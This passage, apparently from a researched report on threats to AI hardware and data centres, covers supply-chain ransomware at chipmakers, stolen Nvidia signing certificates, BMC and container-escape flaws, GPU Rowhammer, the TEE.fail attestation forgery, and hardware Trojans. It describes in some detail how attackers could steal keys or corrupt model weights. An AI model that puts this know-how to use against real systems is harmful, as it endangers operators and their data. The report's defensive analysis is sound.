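*Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies digital surveillance, examines activity that Proofpoint had also documented. Citizen Lab thinks the group behind it probably only breaks into email accounts, perhaps under a contract with the Chinese state, while other groups use the access. If so, the people who send the phishing messages may not know what the stolen mail is for. Attacks on chip companies one month and critics of the government the next would then be weak evidence of the group's own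 aims, because it would be carrying out a client's orders.

### Infected machines and missing parts

On the evening of 3 August 2018, a computer virus began to stop machines in TSMC's factories in Taiwan. According to *TSMC Details Impact of Computer Virus Incident* (TSMC, 2018), staff had made a mistake while installing software on a new machine, and the virus spread once they connected the machine to the company's network. By the afternoon of 5 August, about 80% of the affected machines were running again, and TSMC expected to restore the rest the next day.

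TSMC's annual report for 2018 adds that the new machine was already infected when staff installed it, and that TSMC's firewalls failed to stop the virus spreading. The virus was a variant of WannaCry, ransomware that had infected computers around the world the year before. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Nobody appears to have targeted TSMC deliberately. A security update that would have blocked WannaCry had been available for more than a year, but chipmakers are often slow to install such updates because changing the software on a working machine can disrupt production.

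TSMC first estimated that the infection would reduce its revenue for the quarter by about 3%, and expected to make up the delayed shipments in the next one. Those sales came late, but TSMC never recovered the extra costs, which it later recorded as a loss of NT$2,596 million (US$85 million). The company then introduced an automated system that keeps unprotected machines off its network. The chip industry has since written security standards for factory equipment.

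Five years later, an attack on one supplier delayed deliveries two steps further down the chain. MKS Instruments makes components that control gases, pressure and power inside chipmaking machines. It discovered ransomware on its systems on 3 February 2023, as The Record reported, and could not process orders normally. On 16 February Applied Materials (2023), one of the largest makers of chipmaking machines, forecast sales of about $6.4 billion for the quarter ending in April, after subtracting $250 million for a "cybersecurity event" at a supplier. It didn't name the supplier, but BNN Bloomberg identified MKS from the timing and the description.

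The $250 million is the clearest public figure for damage that a cyberattack passed from one chip company to another. It is nearly 4% of the sales that Applied Materials would otherwise have expected. It is also more than the roughly $200 million in sales that MKS itself expected to lose, according to the trade site optics.org in *MKS optimistic on $200M ransomware recovery* (2023). The comparison is rough because the two companies' quarters don't cover the same months, but a larger loss at the customer makes sense, since a machine that sells for millions can't leave the factory without a component that costs a small fraction of that. MKS's other customers were presumably waiting too.

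But most of the damage was delayed sales. The $250 million was a forecast, and Applied Materials expected to recover the sales later. Its actual revenue for the quarter was $6.63 billion, close to the $6.65 billion its forecast implied it would have earned without the attack. MKS may have recovered faster than expected, or other sales may have been strong. MKS also caught up quickly. Its sales to the chip industry rose by 42% in the following quarter, according to MKS Instruments (2023).

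Extortionists who break into a supplier can also use a large customer's name to demand money. In June 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit listed TSMC as a victim and demanded $70 million. TSMC replied that the gang had broken into Kinmax, a Taiwanese supplier of its computer equipment, and taken information about how servers were set up. TSMC said the breach had not affected its production or its customers' data, and it stopped sharing data with Kinmax. The stolen information is less valuable than a chip design, but an intruder could use it to learn which settings to expect inside the network.

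Ransomware has continued to hit the industry's suppliers. In February 2026 Advantest, a Japanese company that makes machines for testing finished chips, disclosed that an intruder might have put ransomware on parts of its network. The following month Trio-Tech, a much smaller testing-services provider, disclosed an attack on a subsidiary in Singapore. Testing is one of the last steps before delivery, so a long interruption can delay chips that a factory has already finished.

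### Nvidia's stolen certificates

In February 2022 the extortion gang Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' passwords and some confidential company information. Lapsus$ made the unusual demand that Nvidia remove a limit that made its gaming chips slower at mining cryptocurrency. It later demanded that Nvidia publish the source code of its drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls a chip. A gang with the same name later claimed to hold Mercor's files.

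When Nvidia didn't comply, the gang began to release the data, which included two signing certificates. Within days, security researchers found malicious programs that carried Nvidia's signature, including tools for stealing passwords and controlling computers remotely. Some of the samples were probably tests by other researchers, but some appeared to come from criminals, who had nothing to do with the original break-in.

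Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. It made an exception for certain expired certificates so that old hardware would keep working. Drivers have more control over a computer than ordinary programs do, so a malicious driver can do more harm. Owners of Windows computers could block the certificates, but this took some expertise, and a carelessly written rule could also block genuine Nvidia drivers.

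Nvidia learned of the problem after its certificates were public, and it relied on Microsoft to change what Windows accepted. OpenAI, by contrast, replaced its certificates in 2026 before anyone was known to have misused them. Companies tend to forget old keys while guarding the ones they use every day, and Microsoft made a similar mistake with the 2016 key that Storm-0558 used.

The certificates that Lapsus$ published were for Windows software, and there is no public evidence that the gang had a chipmaker's key for signing accelerator firmware. The theft of such a key would be more dangerous for an AI developer, though the thief would still need a way to install malicious firmware on the chips.

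### Late chips and altered chips

Late delivery is the best-documented harm in these cases. A developer can keep running and training its current models on the chips it already has, but its next cluster is delayed. In 2018 and 2023 the companies expected to make up most of the delay within about a quarter, but they had spare capacity to do so. Early 2023 was a slow period for the chip industry. In 2026 factories have little spare capacity for advanced chips, so three lost days at TSMC would probably take longer to make up, and TSMC would have to decide which customers waited.

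The theft of manufacturing secrets affects a developer more slowly. It might help a rival chipmaker improve its products, which could benefit the developer by giving it another supplier. But the theft is a serious loss for governments that restrict chip exports to keep other countries behind in AI.

None of these attackers is known to have altered a chip on its way to a customer. There is no other publicly confirmed case of this either, although people have publicly alleged that some chips contain hidden functions. The nearest confirmed examples involve finished equipment. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, describe how the agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed hidden devices and sent the packages on.

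The 2018 infection showed that malicious software can reach the machines that make chips. Stopping such a machine is far easier than making it produce a chip with a secret change. The machines print circuits from templates called masks, which are made from the customer's design files. To add a hidden circuit, an attacker would have to change the design or the masks, keep the chip working well enough to pass its tests, and avoid notice by engineers who study every unexplained drop in yield. An attacker who managed this would also want the factory to keep running normally, so there would be no halt in production like the one that revealed the 2018 infection.

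## Laboratory attacks on AI servers and graphics processors

Attackers can take over a server without an altered chip. Researchers have defeated several protections in unmodified AI servers. Some attacks began with only an account on a shared machine, while others required unsupervised access to the inside of the server.

### The computer that manages the server

Operators run a server remotely through its baseboard management controller (BMC). Moore (2026) explains in *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that someone who logs in to the BMC can see the server's screen, type on its keyboard, choose what it boots from and install firmware. Some BMCs can also read the server's main memory without the operating system detecting it.

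Operators protect BMCs with a login and usually a separate management network. In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* described a way to bypass the login. Eclypsium, which sells tools for checking firmware, had found the flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers.

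AMI's MegaRAC can accept commands without a password when they come from the server it sits in. But it identified a command's source from information in the command itself, which a remote sender could falsify. Anyone who could reach the baseboard management controller (BMC) over a network could therefore make themselves an administrator. Eclypsium warned that an intruder could then alter firmware, damage parts by raising the voltage, or keep a server restarting. AMI had fixed a similar flaw in 2023, and Eclypsium couldn't tell whether the new one came from an incomplete fix or a later change.

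Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on one Asus server model and on HPE's Cray XD670, which runs AI and scientific work, according to Network World. It also found the flaw in the code of an ASRock Rack device. Many more products could have had the flaw, since SecurityWeek reports that millions of devices contain AMI's BMC, including some from Nvidia, Lenovo and Huawei. SecurityWeek also lists Dell, but Dell told Network World that its servers were unaffected because they use its own controller. Eclypsium searched the public internet and found roughly 1,000 exposed systems that might be vulnerable.

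AMI sent the patch to the server makers, and each maker built it into its own update. Operators then had to take servers out of service to install the update. HPE published its update on 20 March.

On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2024-54085, a baseboard management controller (BMC) flaw, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Federal agencies had until 16 July to address it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, and Eclypsium's *A Historic First* treats the listing as official confirmation that attackers exploit BMCs.

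CISA's listing shows that somebody tried to use the flaw, but not that they got into a real server, let alone one in an AI data centre. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that the agency needs reliable evidence of a real attacker, so scans and researchers' tests don't count. Failed attempts do count, as do attacks on honeypots, which are decoys that defenders set up to attract intruders. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* notes that Eclypsium had published working attack code in March, so an attempt by June is hardly surprising.

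Other databases can make a CISA listing look better supported than it is. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, records "successful exploitation" of this flaw with a confidence of 0.80, but cites only CISA's entry as evidence.

There is better evidence that attackers had used BMCs years earlier. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE's BMCs in 2021. It could erase the server's disks, and when an administrator tried to update the firmware, it faked the update and stayed in place.

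*Lights Out BMC Research*, from Moore's company runZero, lists eight affected BMC families, including MegaRAC and OpenBMC, an open-source alternative. The team used language models to search firmware from 40 vendors, processing 38 billion tokens (the fragments of text that such models process) in a month. It then checked the results in emulators and on nine physical servers, and confirmed 123 flaws. Most of these can be exploited only by someone who already has a login, but four chains of flaws, in the products of three vendors, let an attacker in without one.

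Moore also scanned the internet for management devices. Before this research, an attacker could have entered 2.0% of them without a password, and the new flaws raise that to 22.9%. More than a fifth of the devices were probably honeypots, which he included in the total but didn't test, so the share among real devices is nearer 29%. In a sample of companies' internal networks, he found a share of 29.2%.

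Another weakness, public since 2013, is in IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers. It requires the BMC to send a value computed from the account's password before the other side has proved its identity. An attacker can save that value and test millions of password guesses against it offline. Moore found 24,129 devices on the internet that sent such a value, and a separate scan by Lava found nearly 25,000, according to SecurityBrief. A long random password makes guessing impractical, but the weakness is part of the protocol.

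A well-run AI data centre keeps its BMCs off the internet, so these counts are weak evidence about large developers. But this does not necessarily stop a customer who rents a whole server, because many servers let their own operating system send commands to the BMC. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated that one customer could leave malicious BMC firmware on a server that would still be there for the next customer. Moore notes that providers of such servers now disable the channel between the operating system and the BMC.

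To secure its own data centres, Nvidia has attacked BMC firmware too. Its *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws and nine working exploits. Nvidia also found a flaw in how Supermicro's BMCs checked new firmware. Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025, but another researcher found ways around it, according to *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*.

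### Customers who share a machine

AI clouds often run several customers' programs on one server. They usually separate these programs by putting each one in a container, a package that holds the program and everything it needs. From inside, a container looks like a separate computer. Containers start quickly because all those on a server share the core of one operating system, but a single mistake in that core, or in a tool with similar powers, can break the separation. Virtual machines keep customers further apart because each machine runs its own operating system.

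Containers can't normally use a graphics processor (GPU), so Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives them access. To do this, it has to run on the host, the server outside the containers, with far more privileges than any customer should have, and it has to handle containers that customers wrote.

In September 2024 the cloud-security company Wiz announced a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked a file path before using it, and a malicious container could change what the path pointed to in between. The container could then read the host's whole file system and take control of the host. Wiz estimated that about a third of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, so it issued another in February 2025.

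Wiz found a second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which it named NVIDIAScape and published in July 2025. A helper program that ran with the host's privileges accepted settings from the customer's container. An attacker could exploit this with only three lines in the file that describes a container. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

Both attacks require the victim's server to run a container that the attacker controls. On a company's own machines, the attacker has to trick somebody into running it. In a cloud that runs containers for any paying customer, the attacker can sign up as a customer, and could then reach the models and data of everyone else on the server. Wiz had already shown in 2024 that this can happen on a live service. It uploaded a malicious model to Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, and found that it could have read or altered other customers'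 requests. Replicate fixed the flaw, and Wiz reported no sign that anyone else had exploited it.

Wiz advises operators not to rely on containers alone and to put virtual machines between customers who don't trust each other. A developer can also rent whole servers without sharing them with other customers, but it then has more reason to worry about what the previous customer left in the firmware.

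### Flipped bits in a GPU's memory

Even without a software mistake, one customer may be able to damage another's data through the memory chips. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in the rows beside it enough to change a 1 to a 0 or a 0 to a 1. Researchers demonstrated this effect, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computer memory in 2014.

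GPUs looked like harder targets because their memory refreshes its charges more often, responds more slowly, and arranges its rows in ways that Nvidia doesn't publish. In 2025 Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto overcame these obstacles with an attack called GPUHammer. They produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a card for workstations and smaller servers.

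Although the Toronto experiment produced only eight flips in 48 gigabytes, a single flip was enough to ruin a model. Models often store each weight as a 16-bit number with a part called the exponent, which sets the number's size. Flipping the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary small weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. That huge value dominates everything the model computes from it. In the experiment, one such flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

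The attacker and the victim had to take turns running programs on the same GPU, and the attacker had to get the victim's weights placed over a vulnerable spot in its memory. The team found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre accelerator with a different type of memory, but it tested few cards, so other A100s might behave differently.

Error-correcting code (ECC) stops this attack. The memory stores extra check bits with the data that let the hardware repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. All eight of GPUHammer's flips were single errors that ECC would have repaired. Owners of the A6000 have to switch ECC on, and the Toronto team found that this slows AI work by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. Nvidia responded by recommending ECC, which is on by default in its recent data-centre accelerators.

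Three stronger attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, followed in spring 2026. They flip bits in the tables that record which program may use which part of the GPU's memory, rather than in a model's weights. A program that corrupts its own entry can give itself access to other programs' memory, and from there the researchers reached the host's main memory. Most servers have a component that can confine a GPU to its own share of main memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge needed that component to be off, but GPUBreach, which also came from Toronto, bypassed it by exploiting bugs in Nvidia's driver. The attacks worked on cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. ECC remains the main defence, although it can't repair several flips in the same group of bits.

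The attacks in these experiments pose little risk to an AI developer that trains on the newest data-centre accelerators and doesn't share them, but more to a smaller company that rents part of an older card.

### How a customer can check a distant machine

Normally, whoever controls the host can read everything on it, so an attacker who takes it over exposes every customer. Confidential computing, one of the remedies Guo and Tomlinson propose, is meant to prevent this. Intel's version for virtual machines is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia has offered a version for its accelerators since the H100 generation.

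The protection depends on a chain of steps, each of which relies on the one before:

1. The chipmaker gives each chip a secret key during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. The key stays in the root of trust.
2. When the machine starts, the root of trust computes a digital fingerprint of the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware does the same for the next piece, and so on. Security engineers call this measured start-up. It doesn't stop altered firmware from running, but the alteration shows up in the fingerprints.
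3. The customer sends the machine a random number and asks for remote attestation. The machine signs the fingerprints and the number together. The random number shows that the answer is new and not a recording.
4. The customer checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate, and the fingerprints against a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the customer sends the key that unlocks the model weights, encrypted so that only the attested environment can open it.
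6. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to main memory, so the operator's software sees only scrambled data.

An AI job needs this chain twice, once for the main processor and once for the accelerator. The H100 accelerator encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor but not its own memory, which sits in the same package as the graphics processor. It protects that memory with hardware that blocks outside requests.

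The customer never sees the machine and knows about it only from a signature made with a chip's attestation key, so a thief who has such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how to get such a key. They called the attack TEE.fail, after "trusted execution environment", the technical name for the protected area. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data that passed through. They also needed administrator control of the server's software, which an operator already has.

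The processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without being able to read it. Chipmakers chose this method because it is fast and needs no extra memory. The researchers watched which values repeated while Intel's attestation software was signing, and worked out its secret key without breaking the encryption itself. They did this on a fully updated server that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, even with an AMD feature switched on that hides encrypted data from the host's software.

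An Nvidia accelerator's attestation didn't show which virtual machine the accelerator was serving, so the researchers didn't have to extract a key from one, and did not do so. They could forge the processor's half of the attestation with the stolen Intel key and pair it with a genuine report from an accelerator elsewhere. A customer would have accepted the pair and sent its model to an unprotected machine. Thiergart and colleagues identify a related weakness in Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, whose memory isolation still depends on the protected area of the main processor.

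An operator could open one server, take its key and use it to sign attestations for many others, because an attestation normally proves that some genuine Intel machine signed it, not that the customer's machine did. Intel can cancel a key that it knows has leaked, but a careful thief wouldn't reveal the theft.

TEE.fail belongs to a series of attacks on confidential computing, mostly by university researchers.

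| Attack | What the attacker needs | Protection defeated | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | Brief access to a memory module and about $10 of parts | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD firmware update |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | A $50 device on older (DDR4) memory | AMD SEV-SNP and SGX, an older Intel system | New hardware |
| WireTap, autumn 2025 | A device costing under $1,000 on DDR4 memory | Intel SGX | New hardware |
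| TEE.fail, October 2025 | A device costing under $1,000 on current (DDR5) memory | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | New hardware, though programs can hide some of their secrets better |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD update |

StackWarp, published by the German research centre CISPA, is unusual in this section because the attacker needs no physical access to the machine. An intruder who had taken over the host remotely could use it, and confidential computing is meant to protect against such an intruder. AMD could fix StackWarp with an update, but the DDR4 and DDR5 attacks will keep working on servers already in use because the encryption method is built into the processor.

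### When the operator is the suspect

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks by someone with physical access. AMD said it did not plan to fix TEE.fail. Nvidia said that physical security, together with controls such as Intel's TDX, reduces the risk to its accelerators, but the researchers had used a stolen TDX key to deceive the customer.

The chipmakers' position makes sense if the operator is honest. The operator's guards and cameras keep strangers away from the memory modules, and confidential computing protects against people who can reach the machine only through software, including most of the operator's administrators and anyone who breaks in over the network. Such people pose a large part of the danger. The Storm-0558 group, for example, entered Microsoft's systems without going near a data centre.

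It makes much less sense if the customer doubts the operator itself. The operator owns the servers, employs the guards and can open the servers whenever it likes, and a government might order it to. The customer can't tell from the attestation that this has happened. For a developer that rents from a company it doesn't trust, confidential computing on current hardware makes theft harder but not impossible. Someone has to deliberately install a device and risk a colleague noticing, but $1,000 wouldn't be an obstacle for an intelligence agency.

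Nobody has publicly reported a theft by any of these methods. The researchers worked on their own servers and could try as often as they liked. A thief in a working data centre would have to fit the device without causing a suspicious failure and hide it from maintenance staff. But a thief who succeeded would leave few traces, because the device is passive. The lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety here than for malicious software packages, which thousands of outsiders can examine.

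Better hardware could prevent some of these attacks. If the processor mixed a changing number into each encryption, repeated data would no longer look the same when encrypted, though this would reduce speed and use more memory. Binding the accelerator's attestation to one particular virtual machine would stop attackers from borrowing it. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 in which the accelerator protects its own memory and its security doesn't depend on the main processor.

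### What confidential computing costs

Developers would have less reason to use even a good protection if it wasted much of their computing capacity. The loss of capacity depends mainly on how often data has to leave the accelerator, because every transfer must be encrypted.

Answering users' questions requires few data transfers because the weights stay in the accelerator's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) reports a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on an H100. The loss shrank as the accelerator handled longer questions and more of them at once. At an 8% loss, an operator would need about 87 extra accelerators for every 1,000 to do the same work.

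Protection slows training much more when the work is spread across several accelerators, because they have to exchange results at every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), a University of Southern California study, found that a training step on four protected GPUs took on average about eight times as long as without protection, and in the worst case more than 41 times. Developers are unlikely to accept that for a large model. Nvidia built encryption into the links between its Blackwell accelerators to remove most of this slowdown, and claims nearly the same speed with protection as without. The study used older hardware, so its results don't contradict Nvidia's claim, but the claim needs independent tests at the scale of a real training run.

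For now, confidential computing adds little overhead when a developer runs a finished model. It is harder to justify during training, even though the model's weights need protection then too.

### Open designs for the root of trust

The chain of attestation begins with the root of trust, a component that customers normally can't inspect. Each chipmaker has traditionally designed its own and kept the details secret, but two projects publish their designs.

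Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a block of circuitry that a company builds into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. It holds the chip's identity, measures the first firmware the chip loads and signs attestations. Anyone can read its circuit design and firmware. A second version adds signatures that should withstand future quantum computers, which matters because nobody can replace the block once the chip is made.

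Google started OpenTitan in 2019 with partners including lowRISC, a British non-profit that now runs it. OpenTitan's first product is a separate chip that manufacturers can put on a server board or in a laptop. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making production chips in early 2025.

Several customers and competitors can check a shared open design, while only the owner checks a secret one. Publication alone doesn't make a design safe, though, or prove that the factory built it unaltered. OpenBMC, which is also open, was on runZero's list of BMC families with new flaws. Flaws in a shared design also reach every product that includes it, as MegaRAC's did.

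Neither project encrypts main memory, so neither would stop a device like the one in TEE.fail from recording memory traffic. Caliptra would still help with attestation, because it signs inside its own block of the chip. Intel's attestation software kept its working data in main memory, where the researchers could observe it. Their device could not reach an attestation key that never leaves the chip, so a thief would have to attack the chip itself, which takes more skill and more expensive equipment.

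## Hidden functions in chips: experiments and public accusations

Even when a chip's design is public, someone has to examine the chip itself to check whether the factory followed the design. On a modern processor, that can mean looking for a change to a few transistors among billions.

### Where someone could alter a chip

A chip designer licenses part of its design from other companies as ready-made blocks of circuitry, and arranges the blocks with other companies' software. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists licensed blocks, outside design software and dishonest staff as ways to get a hardware Trojan into a design. Trojans can also be inserted after the design is finished.

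| Stage | Possible change | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed design blocks | Extra logic inside a ready-made circuit | Someone at the licensing company, or an intruder in its systems |
| Design software | A program that adds logic as it turns the engineers' description into a layout, much as Thompson's compiler did with software | Someone at the software company, or an intruder who alters the designer's copy |
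| The designer's own work | Almost anything | An engineer whose colleagues miss the change when they review it |
| Transfer to the foundry | Swapped circuits in the finished layout | One person with access to the files |
| Foundry | Altered transistors or added components | Staff who control the masks or the production process |
| Packaging | An extra chip beside the genuine ones | Packaging staff, and someone to make the extra chip |
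| Board assembly | An extra component on the circuit board | Factory staff, or someone who alters the board's design |

Engineers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits from the foundry's library. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the layout files could swap one cell for another during the transfer to the foundry. The foundry would then print the altered layout as usual, and nobody else there would have to know.

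A Trojan in the original design ends up in every chip, and anyone with the design files has a chance of finding it. A Trojan added at the foundry doesn't appear in those files, and the foundry could add it to only some of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a factory that uses a separate mask for a small part of a batch, so that a customer who takes a few chips apart will probably see only unaltered ones.

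### Two ways to hide a Trojan

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), the extended version of a 2013 paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues hid a Trojan without adding any circuitry. Manufacturers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Changing a transistor's dopants can leave it permanently on or off without altering its shape or wiring. Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware Trojans* quotes the team's claim that the change escapes both detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good.

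The team applied this to the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Programs use the generator to make secret keys. A good 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, too many for anyone to try. The altered generator could produce keys that depended on only 32 unpredictable bits. An attacker who knew about the change would have about 4.3 billion (2^32) values to try, which takes an ordinary computer minutes. The output still looked random to anyone else, and it passed standard statistical tests and the generator's built-in self-test. The team also altered a cryptographic circuit so that its power use revealed the key. It tested both changes in simulation and did not manufacture an altered chip.

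Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan manufactured a chip with a hidden function. Their 2016 design, A2, added a component about the size of a single logic cell to a small processor. The component included a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a nearby wire switched on or off, the capacitor gained a little charge, which leaked away if the wire stopped switching. A program that made the wire switch rapidly for long enough could fill the capacitor, which then flipped the bit that grants administrator rights to a program.

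Factory tests are unlikely to find such a Trojan because the tests would have to run the right instructions many times in a row. The standard test programs that Yang and colleagues ran didn't trigger it. The attacker still needs to run a program on the altered machine, but any paying customer can do that on a shared server. Yang and colleagues used 65-nanometre technology, which was already about ten years old, and they controlled the design. They showed that the circuit works in real silicon, but not that someone could add it at a commercial foundry without the staff noticing.

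Later researchers looked for defences against A2. *T-TER* (2019), for example, proposes routing other wires around the sensitive ones so that an attacker can't reach the sensitive wires without making a visible change.

### Looking for changes under a microscope

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether inspectors could find small changes in four manufactured chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations. One group altered the design files in 40 places so that they no longer matched the chips. The other group photographed the chips from the back with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the files.

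The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The method destroys the chip, so a customer can test samples but not the chips it plans to run.

Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images to find out whether the inspectors had missed the three changes because the pictures were blurred or because the cells really looked alike. For each type of cell, they combined many pictures to remove most of the noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. This method found every change in the original experiment. It also reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but did worse on the 65-nanometre one.

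But Dorschel and colleagues also found, in all four generations, pairs of cells with different functions that look the same or almost the same. Usually one cell's output is the opposite of the other's. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres. The team used such pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, the small open-source processor at the centre of OpenTitan. The backdoor gives a program more privileges than it should have, and an inspector using these images would not see it.

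Sharper images of the same features may not help, because the cells look alike. Some microscope techniques can show dopants, which might distinguish the cells and could also reveal changes like Becker's, but Dorschel and colleagues expect using them across a whole chip to be expensive and difficult. They recommend that designers identify look-alike pairs of cells in advance and avoid using them, which would make the chip only slightly larger or slower. This works only against an attacker who swaps cells. They write that no practical defence exists against a foundry that is free to cheat in any way.

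None of these experiments involved a chip with nearly as many transistors as an AI accelerator. Nvidia's Blackwell has 208 billion, and is made with a much newer process than 28 nanometres. If a cell contains about ten transistors, the four chips that Puschner and colleagues examined had perhaps 15 million between them. Their false-alarm rate was about 1 in 3,000 cells. At that rate, a chip with 10 billion cells would give more than 3 million false alarms to check. The work might be easier than this suggests, because an accelerator contains many copies of the same circuits that inspectors could compare with one another, though an attacker could alter all of them.

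Tests that don't destroy the chip have a similar problem of scale. Some feed a chip many inputs and look for wrong outputs or unusual power use. *ATTRITION* (2022) compares eight such methods. Their developers reported that most of them found between 79% and 97% of Trojans, but had tried them on nothing larger than benchmark circuits and a simple processor. *ATTRITION* argues that the developers had also assumed unrealistic attackers.

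Researchers have found at least one undocumented function in a commercial chip. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported that they could use what they called a backdoor to extract secret keys from Microsemi's ProASIC3, a chip with military uses whose circuits customers configure themselves. Microsemi denied that it had designed the chip to let anyone bypass its customers' security, and other specialists thought the function was probably left over from factory testing. A leftover test function is as useful to an attacker as one planted by a saboteur.

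### The Supermicro report

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. According to the magazine, the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The chips supposedly communicated with the baseboard management controller (BMC) and could let attackers alter the server's software. The magazine cited 17 unnamed sources.

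Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined old and new boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no added chips. Bloomberg stood by its report. In 2021 it published a longer one, reporting that US officials had investigated Supermicro's products for years. Supermicro rejected that report too.

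Hardware implants are feasible. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that altered the data passing between a Supermicro server's baseboard management controller and the chip that stores its firmware. The following year Monta Elkins, another researcher, soldered a $2 chip onto a Cisco firewall and used it to take control of the device. But neither found an implant that someone else had planted.

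Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards in the story. This counts more against the claim than it would for a Trojan inside a chip, because an extra component on a board is visible, and anyone with a genuine board or the drawings can look for it. If almost 30 companies had received altered boards, we might expect at least one board to have reached an independent laboratory. A secret investigation could have kept the boards out of public view, and companies have reasons to deny a breach. Still, these denials were unusually specific for companies that could face legal trouble for misleading their shareholders. The story gives good reason to inspect boards, but the public evidence doesn't support its account of what happened.

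### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator did not publish an analysis of an H20.

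The accusation repeated what some Americans had said they wanted or thought possible. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had said that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He planned a bill requiring regulators to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

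Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its security chief, David Reber, wrote that they have no kill switches either and should never have them.

According to press reports in August, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia asked suppliers to pause work on it. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. These steps don't show that the regulator had found anything, because China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

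Chinese companies owned large numbers of H20s, and China has many specialists who could examine one. They might well miss a Trojan like A2, which a local program triggers. A function for controlling chips from abroad would be easier to find, because it has to receive a message, and a data centre's operator can record the traffic. The lack of published evidence therefore counts against the claim of remote control, but it doesn't rule out other hidden functions.

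### A chip that reports its location

The US government wants to know where exported chips are because smugglers take some of them to China. One method of locating them, ping-based verification, measures how quickly a chip responds to a message.

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows that this chip answered, and not another machine closer to the server.
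3. The landmark server measures the time between question and answer.

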